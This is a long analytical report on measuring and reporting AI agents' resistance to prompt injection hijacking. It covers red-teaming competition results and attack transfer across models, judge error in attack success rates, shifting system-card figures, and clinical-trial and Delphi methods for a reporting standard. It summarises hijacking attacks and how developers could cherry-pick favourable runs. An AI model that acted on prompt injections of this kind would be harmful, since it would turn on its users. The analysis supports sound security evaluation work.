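The concealment rule also affects the comparison. Gemini 2.5 Pro took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, and about 53% of those attempts also passed the other checks, which gives the published 8.5%. For Opus 4.5 that share was 23.7%, which implies it took the harmful action in roughly 2% of attempts. It is fair to say either that Gemini's published rate is 17 times that of Opus 4.5 or that its hijacking rate, counting every harmful action, is only about eight times as high.

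Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 of the successful attacks against all 13 models to see which attacks transferred. The 44 attacks that had broken Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models, while attacks that had broken Qwen3 VL, one of the weakest models, never worked on Opus 4.5. This suggests that attacks found on the strongest model would also expose weaknesses in the others, which is encouraging for a shared test. But a fixed collection of attacks can favour strong models. Only 44 of the 2,679 attacks came from Opus 4.5, so a score on the whole collection mostly reflects how well a model resists attacks that worked on weaker ones. The ranking also changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro had been the easiest target by a wide margin when people could attack freely, but Qwen3 VL and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier both did worse in the rerun.

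The competition was not a controlled trial. Participants chose which models to attack, a small number of skilled people had a large influence on the results, and the organisers ran each attack only once. They also asked developers to switch off any safeguards, so the success rates apply to models, not products. The uneven effort is probably less damaging than it sounds, since most models faced between 130 and 160 different people and the number of attackers was not clearly related to the success rate. CAISI considers this kind of comparison useful to people choosing a model for agents.

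Gray Swan plans to repeat the exercise every quarter with new scenarios and the latest models. That would keep the test current but make results difficult to compare over time. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier competition in which over 60,000 of 1.8 million attacks on 22 models succeeded, or about 3.3%. The rate in the later competition was almost the same, at 3.2%, but this doesn't show that agents' resistance was unchanged, because the organisers had changed the models, the scenarios and the definition of success.

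### When two success rates can be compared

The most careful argument against comparing such numbers comes from Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft (2026). In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, they ask what must be true for a difference between two attack success rates to be meaningful. Their main example is jailbreaking, in which a user gets a chatbot to comply with a harmful request, but the argument also applies to other attacks.

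They start with a hypothetical drug trial in which 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% on the standard one. These rates describe only the patients in the trial, so researchers who claim that the new treatment is better are using them to estimate survival in a wider population. If the 65% had been measured after two years and the 40% after three, adding more patients would not make the two rates comparable.

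An attack success rate is likewise an estimate of an underlying probability. To say which probability, a tester has to specify what counts as success, what range of goals the attacker might have, and the conditions under which the attacker works. Chouldechova and colleagues call this specification a probabilistic threat model. They argue that two rates support a comparison when both of these conditions hold:

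- *Conceptual coherence* means that the two underlying probabilities are worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival fail this condition.
- *Measurement validity* means that each published rate is a sound measurement of the probability it is supposed to estimate.

Their example of incoherence is a study that reported success rates of 89% for a new jailbreak and 31% for an established one on the same Llama 2 model. The study sampled 392 responses to each harmful request with the new method and judged the most promising one, but sampled only one response with the old method. A request that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 tries, so the new method could have scored far higher even if it was no better than the old one.

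Chouldechova and colleagues then tested the effect of repetition alone. They gave another Llama 2 model plain harmful requests 50 times each, without a jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers increased. At least one answer counted as a success for 83% of the requests. An earlier study, using a somewhat different judge, had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks on that model.

The validity condition can fail even when two tests are identical. Someone or something has to decide whether each attack succeeded, and that judge makes mistakes. If α is the true success rate, the expected published rate is

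TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α),

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. Take two systems that both give way half the time. On the first system, the judge recognises 90% of the successes and miscounts 30% of the failures, so the published rate is 60%. On the second, it recognises 76% and miscounts 16%, so the published rate is 46%. The judge is 80% accurate on both systems, and they are equally safe.

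Errors of this kind matter even more at the low rates now common in hijacking tests. If an agent is hijacked in 0.5% of attempts, and the judge recognises 90% of those but also counts 1% of the failed attempts as successes, the published rate will be about 1.4%, and roughly two-thirds of the reported successes will be false alarms. The choice of judge can also reverse a ranking. In one jailbreaking study that Chouldechova and colleagues cite, the success rate was 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet under a rule-based judge, but 64% and 36% under a ChatGPT judge.

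For that reason, they warn supporters of common benchmarks that "standardization of the experimental setup is not enough". The warning applies less to hijacking than to jailbreaking, because code can check whether an agent sent an email, while people disagree about whether an answer is harmful. But these checks can also be wrong. In *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation*, a reported attack success rate of 62.8% against a small Llama model fell to 0% after corrections to the test software. The original figure came largely from faulty scoring and from attacks that never reached the model.

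Chouldechova and colleagues would keep success rates, but they recommend that testers define what they are measuring, choose probabilities that are worth comparing, check that their test cases represent the harm in question, and report the judge's errors separately for each system. A supporter of a minimum list could adopt all four recommendations.

### A reasoned case in place of a figure

The stronger conclusion, that nobody should rest a safety claim on any fixed success rate, needs support from other work. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that the type of risk named in the red-teamers' instructions changed the results about as much as changing the model did. In *Proprietary Problems*, Conley and Chang (2026) of the networking company Cisco found that models ranked differently under single prompts than under attacks over several turns. Both papers suggest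 that a success rate depends on both the attacker and the target, so a buyer who expects different attackers can't assume that the rate will hold.

*Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) considers an attacker who already has access to a system but does not use that access until testing is over. A tester can design a certificate so that a system with a high failure rate has only a small chance of passing. The certificate can be statistically valid without giving a probability that the system is safe, because the attacker behaves differently once the system has passed.

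*Prompt Injection Testing Without Publishing a Misuse Manual* proposes that developers instead publish a report modeled on the assurance case, a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The report would describe the whole system, including the tools and permissions around the model, then the attackers considered, the kinds of attack tried, the failures found and the risk that remains. The essay also proposes replacing the percentage as the main result with the "maximum authority crossed", the most serious thing an attack made the system do. If an email assistant tries to send out the calendar and a permission check stops it, the model has failed but the system has prevented the leak. A success rate may count this attempt the same way as one in which the calendar was sent.

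Samadi (2026) reaches a similar position in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim* by reading system cards as documents. He argues that readers should be able to see what a developer tested, what it compared the result with, which safeguards were on and what uncertainty remains. The gap between Opus 4.8's browser rates with and without safeguards shows why readers need to know which safeguards were on.

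An obvious objection is secrecy. The essay on misuse would keep the exact attack texts in a restricted record, but it concedes that a confidential annex can be used to hide bad results. It would therefore still require developers to state publicly which version failed, whether the harmful action went through and whether they have fixed the fault. That requirement helps only if someone outside the company, such as the auditor, can read the restricted record.

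Assurance cases would also be harder to use than figures. A buyer can't rank four long arguments by four companies, each about a different system. Each company would also be writing its own defence. Much of what a good case contains, such as the system boundary and the state of the safeguards, could be listed just as well. The main disagreement is about whether readers may then draw conclusions from comparing two companies' entries.

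### Where the proposals part

The case for a minimum list is clearest if developers choose which results to publish after seeing them, because the list would expose omissions. If developers are just running different tests, a shared test would address the problem more directly. The choice therefore depends heavily on how common selective reporting is.

Researchers also need a way to agree on the list. One option is the Delphi procedure, which is used in medicine, but its value depends on whether the panel's answer reflects the evidence or the voting rules. The choice of panel members is just as contentious. Developers know the most about these tests but also have the most to gain from easy ones, and they helped shape the 2026 competition that included their own models.

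The sharpest dispute is over whether attackers undermine the comparison with medicine. People who prefer a reasoned case think they do, because attackers, unlike diseases, can study a test and adapt to it. Gray Swan's answer is to keep collecting new attacks. Supporters of a list would have to show that each item on it stays meaningful as the attacks used to measure it change.

They would also have to decide what goes on the list, including whether the main entry should be a rate or the worst action that an attack achieved. Any of the three proposals would need developers to cooperate, including those whose results would look bad.

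## Evidence of selective reporting in clinical trials and in AI model reports

Researchers have caught selective reporting in medicine by comparing what a trial planned to measure with what its authors published. Outsiders can rarely do this with AI hijacking tests, because developers seldom publish a plan before they test. Several studies document gaps in AI reports, and one documents companies choosing their best scores on a popular leaderboard. None establishes that developers choose their hijacking figures this way.

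### Comparing protocols with publications

Before a clinical trial starts, its researchers write a protocol that lists the outcomes they will measure, and ethics committees keep copies. In *Empirical Evidence for Selective Reporting of Outcomes in Randomized Trials*, Chan, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2004) examined the 1994 and 1995 files of the ethics committees for Copenhagen and Frederiksberg, Denmark. Of 274 randomised trials, 102 had led to a journal article. Those 102 trials had 3,736 outcomes in total, and Chan and colleagues checked whether the articles gave enough data on each one for a meta-analysis.

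In the median trial, the articles failed to fully report 50% of the outcomes on benefit and 65% of those on harm. For benefit, the odds of full reporting were 2.4 times as high for statistically significant results (those that chance alone would rarely produce) as for other results. For harm, they were 4.7 times as high. An odds ratio of 2.4 would arise, for example, if articles fully reported 71% of significant results and 50% of the rest. Both estimates are rough, since only 50 trials could contribute to the first and 18 to the second.

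Chan and colleagues also looked at primary outcomes, the results that a trial names as its most important. Of the 82 trials that named any, 51 (62%) had dropped, demoted, added or promoted one by the time of publication, and no article mentioned the change. The changes favoured significant results in only slightly more trials (16) than non-significant ones (14), with 11 mixed and 10 unclear, so the odds ratios are better evidence that results influence reporting than the 62% is.

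Of the 49 researchers who answered a questionnaire, 42 said at first that they had no unreported outcomes, but their protocols and articles showed that all 42 did. Researchers from 23 trials eventually gave reasons for leaving out results on benefit. Seven cited a lack of statistical significance, seven a lack of journal space and seven a lack of clinical importance.

### Finding a missing outcome without the protocol

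Most readers don't have access to an ethics committee's files. Kirkham, Dwan and colleagues (2010), in *The impact of outcome reporting bias in randomised controlled trials*, worked out a way to look for missing results without them. Their study, ORBIT, examined 283 Cochrane reviews. They took the main outcome of each review and looked for trials that should have supplied it but didn't. Assessors then gave each of these trials a grade:

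- A to D mean that the researchers clearly measured and analysed the outcome but published only part of the result, or none of it.
- E and F mean that they measured it but may not have analysed it.
- G and H mean that the report doesn't mention the outcome. The assessor has to judge whether the researchers probably measured it (G) or probably didn't (H).
- I means that they clearly didn't measure it.

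Of 2,486 assessable trials, 712 lacked full data on the review's main outcome. For 359 of these, the assessors strongly suspected that data had been left out because of the results. Ninety-six reviews (34%) included at least one such trial.

The team wrote to the trials' authors and tested the grades against their replies, which covered 62 trials. Eight of those trials had left out results in a biased way, and the grades had flagged seven of them. The grades had also flagged 11 of the other 54, so only 7 of the 18 flags were correct. The true share of correct flags could be higher, because authors who had hidden a result may have been less likely to reply or to admit it. Even so, the 34% is the share of reviews with a suspect trial, and many of those suspicions may be wrong.

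Kirkham and colleagues then estimated how much the missing results could matter. In 19 of the 81 reviews suitable for the calculation, the treatment's apparent effect shrank by at least 20%. Eight of 42 statistically significant findings stopped being significant. These are worst-case estimates, because the method assumes the largest bias that the missing trials could cause.

ORBIT excluded another 14 reviews because their main outcome was poorly defined. It gives the example of relapse in schizophrenia, which has no standard definition. Relapse can mean a worse symptom score or a return to hospital, so nobody can tell whether a given trial left it out. This is a good argument for a core outcome set, because readers can identify an omission only if they agree on what should have been reported. "Prompt injection robustness" currently lacks a standard definition too.

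### What happened when someone checked the journals

By 2015, many countries required researchers to register a trial's outcomes publicly before it began. Hundreds of journals have endorsed CONSORT, a guideline under which authors should report every planned outcome and declare any change. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) tested whether five leading journals listed as CONSORT endorsers followed the guideline. It checked all 67 trials that the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), *The Lancet*, *JAMA*, the *BMJ* and *Annals of Internal Medicine* published over six weeks.

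The team compared each article with the trial's protocol if a pre-trial version was public, but only 29 trials had one. For the rest, it used the last registry entry from before the trial began. The team counted outcomes with openly declared changes as correctly reported.

Authors correctly reported 76% of primary outcomes and 55% of secondary ones. They also added an average of 5.4 new outcomes per trial without saying they were new. The team sent the journals correction letters about 58 of the 67 trials (87%), and the journals published 23 of the letters. *NEJM* and *JAMA* rejected every letter. *The Lancet* published 80% of the letters it received, after an average delay of 150 days.

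The editors' replies help explain why the rule had so little effect. *NEJM* said that it had never required authors to comply with CONSORT and that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which took the COMPare team one to seven hours per trial. *NEJM* and *JAMA* both cited lack of space, although authors had used space to report unplanned outcomes. The editors of *Annals* argued that planned outcomes can turn out to be wrong, and wrote that pre-specification "is not an altar at which to worship". That is a reasonable concern, and CONSORT already addresses it by letting authors change an outcome if they disclose the change.

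The COMPare team deliberately did not discuss motives in its letters, and the 87% includes departures that may have been harmless. Goldacre and colleagues cite a 2015 review of earlier studies that found a changed primary outcome in a median of 31% of trials. Eight of those studies examined the direction of the changes, which favoured significant results in about half of the trials. In medicine, there is therefore strong evidence that authors depart from their plans without telling readers, and reasonable evidence that they sometimes do so because of the results.

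### Four explanations for a gap in a system card

A reader who finds a gap in a system card usually has less to go on than ORBIT's assessors did. There are four possible explanations, which call for different evidence:

| What the developer did | What the reader finds | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Never measured the outcome | No figure | A statement that it ran no test |
| Measured it and kept the result back | No figure | An advance plan, a full log of tests or an auditor |
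| Changed the measure between releases | A figure that doesn't line up with the last one | Results for one model on both measures |
| Published the result without the details | A figure with no clear meaning | The unit, attempts, attacker and safeguards |

Either of the first two explanations could account for Google's missing figure for Gemini 3. Its model card lists prompt injection under mitigations, which suggests that Google may have tested for it, and an ORBIT assessor might lean towards a G. But that would be a guess, and ORBIT's flags were wrong more often than right in the sample the team could check. OpenAI's score of 0.963 for GPT-5.5 is easier to classify, because the company published the figure but not its definition.

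### Missing details in AI reports

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Reuel and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports that developers and outside testers had published on advanced AI models between 2023 and early 2025. They scored each report on nine items, giving 0 if it didn't cover the item, 1 if it covered it minimally and 2 if it covered it fully. The overall average was 0.86. Average scores were highest for acknowledging limitations (1.30), describing what was tested (1.25) and describing how it was tested (1.15). They were lowest for the testers' access and resources (0.35) and for integrity, which covers how the developer chose and paid the testers (0.15).

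Practice varied even within one company, with four Google DeepMind documents scoring between 0.56 and 1.44. None of the 20 reports said when its findings would no longer apply, for instance after further training or a change to the product around the model. This matters for hijacking because a new tool or safeguard can change the result.

These scores measure how much a report discloses. A report that disclosed that nobody had reviewed it, and justified this, would get full marks for review. A low score is therefore not evidence of a bad test, let alone a bad motive. One expert whom Staufer and colleagues interviewed attributed some of the gaps to time pressure and to a belief that technical details were enough to show a test's quality.

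Reuel and colleagues found similar gaps on a much larger scale when they applied Evaluation Cards to about 100,000 published results. At least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. Reports on agent tests never included the evaluation plan or its limits. They also compared 180 cases where a developer and an outside party had both reported on the same model and benchmark. The outside parties gave 16.6% of the basic settings, and the developers gave none.

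The size of these gaps is weak evidence of selective reporting. Temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, is often missing, but leaving it out doesn't make a model look better. Most such omissions are probably habit. Some may occur because the platform imports many results from leaderboards and other collections that may never have recorded the setting.

Two other findings bear more directly on selective reporting. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs, only one party had reported a result, so readers usually have no second figure to compare with the developer's. The field for a link to a preregistered plan was empty for all 635 benchmarks. The platform may have missed some plans, but a researcher who wanted to repeat Chan's study on AI models would have almost none to work from.

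### Choosing the best of many scores

The clearest evidence of selective reporting in AI comes from a leaderboard that doesn't test security. On Chatbot Arena, people enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed two million of these contests between 243 models from 42 providers. They found that the organisers let a few companies privately test many unreleased versions of their models and publish only the scores they wanted. In one month before the release of Llama 4, Meta had 27 private variants on the site.

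Choosing the highest score creates a bias even if every score is measured honestly. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above the true value. Real versions differ, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine. Singh and colleagues accept that there are good reasons for private testing, but they object to the withdrawal of scores. They want the Arena to publish every score permanently and to limit private variants, for example to three per company at a time.

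Many of the paper's authors work at Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and they became interested in the problem after the Arena showed one of Cohere's models to users less often than they expected. This conflict of interest is a reason for caution about their broader charge of favouritism, but it has little bearing on their count of Meta's variants.

A developer could do the same with a hijacking test. Suppose that an attacker has a 5% chance of hijacking an agent in each of 129 web environments. A single run would find six or seven hijacked environments on average. If the developer ran the whole test ten times and published only the lowest result, it would report about three on average, or 2.3%, which is less than half the true rate. This calculation assumes that results are independent across environments and runs. If the same few environments are hijacked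 every time, the developer gains less from repeating the test. None of these studies found a developer doing this with hijacking results, but a reader of a system card could not tell if one had.

### How Anthropic's measures changed

Anthropic has published enough hijacking results for readers to track how its measures changed between releases, and the browser test changed most. The figures below come from Anthropic, VentureBeat, The Decoder and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, which summarizes the results in the Mythos Preview system card.

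| Model tested | Test | What the percentage counts | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, up to 100 attempts per environment | Attacks | 8.0%, or 1.4% with improved safeguards |
| Opus 4.6, in the Mythos Preview card | 148 cases | Apparently environments | 80.4%, or 7.4% with safeguards |
| Mythos Preview, in its own card | 148 cases | Apparently environments | 0.7%, or 0% with safeguards |
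| Opus 4.8 | Professional red-teamers, ten tries in each of 129 environments | Attempts | 31.5%, or 0.5% with safeguards |
| Mythos Preview, in the Opus 4.8 card | Same as for Opus 4.8 | Attempts | 5.9% without safeguards |
| Opus 5 | 129 environments | Environments | 0% |

Without safeguards, the reported rate goes from 8.0% for Opus 4.5 to 80.4% for Opus 4.6, then to 31.5% for the next Opus model. The 8.0% is a share of attacks, but the 80.4% seems to be a share of environments, since it equals 119 out of 148 and the summary gives Mythos Preview's result as 1 out of 148. These two kinds of rate can't be compared. A reader who followed only the Opus figures could therefore conclude, without good evidence, that Opus 4.6 was ten times as easy to hijack as Opus 4.5 and that Anthropic then partly fixed the problem.

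Mythos Preview was given both of the later tests, so its results give some idea of how the redesign affected the figures. In its own card, the attacker succeeded in 0.7% of cases. In the Opus 4.8 card, 5.9% of attempts succeeded, and the share of environments with at least one success must be at least that high. The figures don't show why Anthropic redesigned the test, but in this case the change made its own model look much worse.

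The tool-use results also appear to come from different tests. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 on Gray Swan's benchmark was 4.7% on one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. Opus 5's rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts appears to come from a newer test, so the fair comparison is with Opus 4.8's 5.5% on that test, not with Opus 4.5's 33.6%, which would imply a seventeenfold improvement.

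Other parts of Anthropic's reporting were more stable. The Opus 4.6 card has separate sections on adaptive attacks in coding, computer use and browser use, and the Opus 5 card reports gains in all three. VentureBeat took a single-attempt rate of 17.8% for computer use from the Opus 4.6 card. The summary of the Mythos Preview card repeats that figure, so readers can compare those two models directly.

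When a developer changes a test, readers can still follow the trend if the developer also runs an older model on the new test, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8. Developers could also list in one place what has changed in the tests since the previous card, which would serve the same purpose as CONSORT's rule on declared changes. The Opus 4.5 card has a similar list near the start, showing the edits Anthropic made after release, including corrected typing errors.

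### Where a list helps and where preregistration is needed

A minimum list would expose omissions, as its supporters argue. If it specifies which figures to publish, it would also stop developers from choosing among several true results. For example, a developer might test four surfaces, count successes both by attempt and by scenario, run each test with and without safeguards, and try two reasoning settings. It would then have 32 figures from which to choose a headline.

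But a list can't stop a developer from repeating the test until it gets a good figure. The developer that published the best of ten runs would have filled in every line truthfully. The usual remedy is preregistration, in which researchers publish their plan before collecting data.

*PREP-Eval v1.0*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a six-phase preregistration protocol for AI evaluations. In the first three phases, evaluators set their goals, choose and justify their methods, decide how they will analyse the data, and write a project plan. They then submit the plan to a repository that records the date. The remaining phases cover data collection, analysis and conclusions. Like CONSORT, the protocol allows changes that are disclosed. Evaluators may adjust the plan if a pilot test goes wrong or the data look odd, but they have to explain every departure in the final report.

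For a hijacking test, the plan would need to specify the model version, the safeguards, the surfaces, the number of attempts, the rule for counting a success and the number of complete runs. If the attacker adapts, the plan couldn't list the attacks in advance, but it could set the attacker's time and computing power. Developers could keep a dated copy of the plan sealed until launch, which would largely address any concern that a public plan would reveal an unreleased model.

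PREP-Eval has had little connection to hijacking so far. Of the six examples that Carro and colleagues work through, the closest to hijacking is an exercise in getting GPT-3 to make false statements. They consider PREP-Eval most useful to small and medium-sized teams without established procedures.

A larger difficulty is that AI tests leave fewer traces than clinical trials. A trial needs patients and an ethics committee's approval, so it is hard to run in secret, but an AI developer can run a hijacking test overnight on its own computers. It could try several designs privately and register only the one on which its model does best, though a minimum list would limit this by fixing what the developer must report. It could also run the test first and register the plan afterwards. To rule that out, someone outside the company would have to run the test or see a complete log of earlier runs.

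COMPare's results suggest that someone also needs to check trial reports against their registered plans, since most of the 67 trials it examined had undisclosed departures from their registered or published plans. Checking system cards should take less work. COMPare's team had 67 trials to check in six weeks, at up to seven hours each, while OpenAI published four safety documents in eleven weeks during its busiest recent stretch.

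## How a Delphi panel reaches agreement, and how much the rules decide

A minimum list would limit developers' choice of figures, but someone has to decide what goes on it. Groups that develop core outcome sets usually ask a panel, using the Delphi procedure. In April 2016, Williamson and colleagues counted 127 core outcome sets in progress, and 108 of them (85%) involved a Delphi survey. The result depends on the panel's opinions, but also on how the organisers word the items, what feedback they show the members and how they count the votes. Any one of the organisers' choices can put an item on the list or keep it off.

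### Scope and the long list

The organisers first define the scope. For a hijacking list, they would have to decide, for instance, whether it applies only to reports published when a model is released, and whether coding tools and browser assistants should share a list.

Researchers then collect every outcome that a panel might want to consider. They search the published trials, copy out each outcome in its original wording and group those that mean the same thing. This can take a lot of work. One review of colorectal cancer surgery found 17 definitions of anastomotic leakage, a leak where the surgeon has rejoined the bowel. A review of weight-loss surgery found 41 assessments of weight, which the researchers merged into one item for the panel to rate. Williamson and colleagues recommend that two researchers do the grouping independently and that a senior colleague settle their disagreements.

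Merging outcomes keeps the questionnaire short but can remove important differences between them. If the organisers of a hijacking panel merged per-attempt and per-scenario rates into "attack success rate", the panel would probably approve the item by a large majority, and developers could keep reporting whichever rate they preferred.

A long list taken from published studies also reflects what earlier researchers thought worth measuring. Organisers can fill the gaps by interviewing patients and by letting panel members suggest items in the first round. A search of system cards would find many success rates, but probably not whether a hijacked agent tells its user afterwards, so someone would have to suggest that outcome.

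### Rating, feedback and rating again

Dalkey and Helmer developed the Delphi technique at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Panel members answer a questionnaire separately and anonymously, so a senior or forceful member has less influence than in a meeting. In core outcome work, they commonly rate each outcome from 1 to 9. A rating of 1 to 3 means the outcome has limited importance, 4 to 6 means it is important but not critical, and 7 to 9 means it is critical. Some surveys add an "unable to score" option for members who lack the expertise to judge an outcome.

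After the first round, members see a summary of the scores, which may be an average or a chart of all the scores, often next to their own ratings. Some organisers also share the reasons that members gave. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a Delphi study of 272 experts that ran from September to November 2025, the experts received charts of the ratings, the written reasons with names removed, and summaries of those reasons.

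The members then rate the items again. Core outcome projects typically have two or three rounds. Each round stays open for two or three weeks, and the organisers need about as long to analyse the answers and prepare the next one, so three rounds take three or four months.

A second round of rating may change scores less than the procedure's reputation suggests. In a project on glue ear in children with cleft palate, participants changed their scores on only a small percentage of outcomes between the first two rounds. If that is typical, a panel's result depends mostly on members' initial opinions and on the rule that turns ratings into decisions.

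### The usual rule and the meeting afterwards

Under the most familiar rule, an item enters the core set if at least 70% of the panel rate it 7 to 9 (critical) and fewer than 15% rate it 1 to 3 (unimportant). The rule can also work in reverse, excluding an item if at least 70% rate it 1 to 3 and fewer than 15% rate it 7 to 9. Many items satisfy neither condition and remain undecided.

Williamson and colleagues recommend that representatives of the main groups then meet to discuss the results, vote again if necessary, and agree on the final set. Researchers know little about how well these meetings work. A review found only ten published examples, nine of them face to face. Most lasted about half a day, and the reports often didn't say who moderated. Once the set is final, its developers choose an instrument for each outcome.

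Two sets of standards cover this process. COS-STAR sets out what developers should report about how they made a core outcome set, while COS-STAD sets minimum standards for the design of the work. Jamie Kirkham, who had earlier led the ORBIT study of missing trial results, also led COS-STAD. The paper, by Kirkham, Davis and colleagues (2017), *Core Outcome Set-STAndards for Development*, lists 11 standards in three areas:

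- *Scope.* Developers specify the setting, the health condition, the population and the interventions.
- *People.* They involve researchers who will use the set, health professionals with experience of the condition, and patients or their representatives.
- *Process.* They consider the views of both professionals and patients when drawing up the initial list, and they avoid ambiguous wording. They also describe in advance how they will score items and define consensus, and the criteria for including, dropping or adding outcomes.

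Kirkham and colleagues chose these standards through a Delphi survey, followed by a management group's review of the items that failed. To pass the survey, an item needed a rating of 7 to 9 from at least 70% of each of four groups. The smallest group had 11 patient representatives in the final round, so four of them could have blocked an item that the other 222 participants all supported. Only 8 of the 20 candidate items passed, and the management group then added three of the other 12.

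One of the three was the standard that developers should set criteria for including outcomes in advance. It had not met the criterion the project itself set in advance, but the management group added it for consistency with the standard on scoring. The decision was sensible, and the team published the anonymised votes so that readers could check it. Still, a small committee chose 3 of the 11 standards after more than 200 survey participants had failed to agree on them.

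### One invented vote under eight rules

Suppose a panel of 100 people is drawing up a minimum list for reporting hijacking results. The members are academics, staff of AI developers, independent auditors and staff of government AI security institutes. One item is "report results with safeguards off". All the votes below are invented.

| Group | Members | Rate it 7–9 | Rate it 4–6 | Rate it 1–3 |
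|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 40 | 36 (90%) | 4 | 0 |
| Developer staff | 30 | 12 (40%) | 2 | 16 |
| Auditors | 15 | 12 (80%) | 3 | 0 |
| Institute staff | 15 | 14 (93%) | 1 | 0 |
| Whole panel | 100 | 74 (74%) | 10 | 16 |

Nearly three-quarters of the panel consider the item critical, but whether it enters the list depends on the rule:

| Rule for including an item | The relevant votes | Result |
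|---|---|---|
| At least 80% of the panel rate it 7–9 | 74% | Fails |
| At least 75% of the panel rate it 7–9 | 74% | Fails |
| At least 70% of the panel rate it 7–9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1–3 | 74% and 16% | Fails |
| At least 70% of every group rate it 7–9 | Developer staff: 40% | Fails |
| At least half of every group rate it 7–9 | Developer staff: 40% | Fails |
| At least 60% rate it 7–9 in three of the four groups | 90%, 80% and 93% | Passes |
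| More than 70% rate it 7–9 in two groups | Three groups do | Passes |
| More than 70% rate it 7–9 and fewer than 15% rate it 1–3 in any one group | Three groups do | Passes |

Researchers have used six of these eight rules in real projects. The exceptions are the rule requiring half of every group and the rule requiring more than 70% in two groups.

Several failures are very close. One more favourable vote would satisfy the 75% rule. Under the usual rule, the item would pass if two of its opponents raised their ratings from 3 to 4, even though they would still not consider it critical. Some projects set the limit at "15% or less" instead of "fewer than 15%", and under their rule one such change would be enough.

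The rules also determine what each group can block or add. If every group must approve an item, developer staff can block any figure that would embarrass their employers. If one group's approval is enough, developer staff lose that veto but could add an item that everyone else considers trivial. Williamson and colleagues warn that lenient rules can make the list too long to be a minimum and that strict rules can exclude key outcomes.

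Counting the whole panel together gives no group a formal veto, but the result then depends on the size of each group. If the four groups in the example had equal weight, average support would be 76% and average opposition 13%. The item would then pass both the usual rule and the 75% rule without anyone changing their vote. A project on gout pooled the ratings of 26 rheumatologists and three industry representatives, so its results almost inevitably reflected the rheumatologists' views.

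### How organisers justify a threshold

Williamson and colleagues found that developers rarely justify their choice of rule. Even when they do, the reasons can be weak. *Guidance List for repOrting Bibliometric AnaLyses (GLOBAL)* (2026), a guideline for studies that analyse publication data, required 80% of responses to fall between 7 and 9. It based this on "general agreement within the literature", but the paper it cites reports that the usual threshold is 75%. The organisers also wanted the threshold to make their findings more robust. A higher threshold gives more confidence in the items that pass but leaves more items undecided.

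Some projects define consensus as similarity between the ratings. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts used five-point scales to rate how vulnerable different groups were to AI risks and how responsible those groups were for dealing with the risks. Consensus meant that at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median, the middle rating, and more than 60% were exactly on it. A panel that almost unanimously rated a group "minimally" responsible would meet this definition. That suits a study of what experts think, but for an item to go on a minimum list, the experts also have to think it is important.

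*Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* combined the two ideas. It required a median of at least 6 and an interquartile range, the spread of the middle half of the ratings, of no more than 2. A peer reviewer asked why it had not also required a minimum level of satisfaction, since two items had each received a rating of 1. The interquartile range depends little on the lowest quarter of the ratings, so a determined minority may have no effect on it. In the invented vote, the result would be the same whether the 16 opponents chose 1 or 3, and would depend on how the other 84 members had spread their ratings.

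None of these definitions is obviously correct, which is the best reason to choose one before the vote. Organisers who wait until they have seen the ratings can pick a rule that gives them the list they wanted, much as a trial researcher can by changing the main outcome after seeing the data. For a hijacking list, the organisers could publish the rule with the questionnaire and later release the ratings by group, so anyone could apply the other rules and see which items depended on the choice of rule.

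### What a percentage leaves out

The item in the example has failed the usual rule, but the panel hasn't rejected it, because far fewer than 70% rated it 1 to 3. It would normally go to the meeting, where members could find out why 16 people opposed it, since the ratings don't show their reasons. Some might think the figure irrelevant because their customers always have the safeguards on, and others might fear that it would help attackers.

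*The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) criticises Delphi panels and similar methods for losing this kind of detail. It proposes replacing simple percentage thresholds with four categories of consensus: strong, conditional, operational and divergent. The model uses AI to help a small panel of senior experts combine their reasoning, but organisers could separate conditional agreement from outright opposition without AI.

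Ordinary core outcome sets can include conditions too. The set for rheumatoid arthritis includes joint damage on X-rays only for trials that follow patients for more than a year. A hijacking panel could similarly require results with safeguards off only for models that other companies can build on through an API, since those companies have the most use for the figure. This condition might win over some opponents who consider the figure irrelevant, but probably not those who worry about attackers.

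### The Evals Consensus Delphi

AI researchers have already run a Delphi on how to test AI systems in general. Evals-Consensus is a loose alliance of people and organisations whose head of methodology is David Manheim, according to Future of Life Institute's *Why AI Evaluations Are Broken and How to Fix Them*. The project began with a preregistered protocol and an open invitation. *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) invited readers to volunteer through the website, and the organisers wanted participants from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. The drawback of an open invitation is that people who volunteer for a project on better evaluation are likely to favour more thorough practices than the average developer.

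The project also included a systematic literature review, which Reuel and colleagues later used for Evaluation Cards. The reviewers preregistered their method, found 748 candidate papers and kept 52 that proposed practices or reporting standards for AI evaluation. Two reviewers independently extracted 730 recommendations from these papers and sorted them by type and purpose, with high agreement. Medical researchers build a long list in a similar way.

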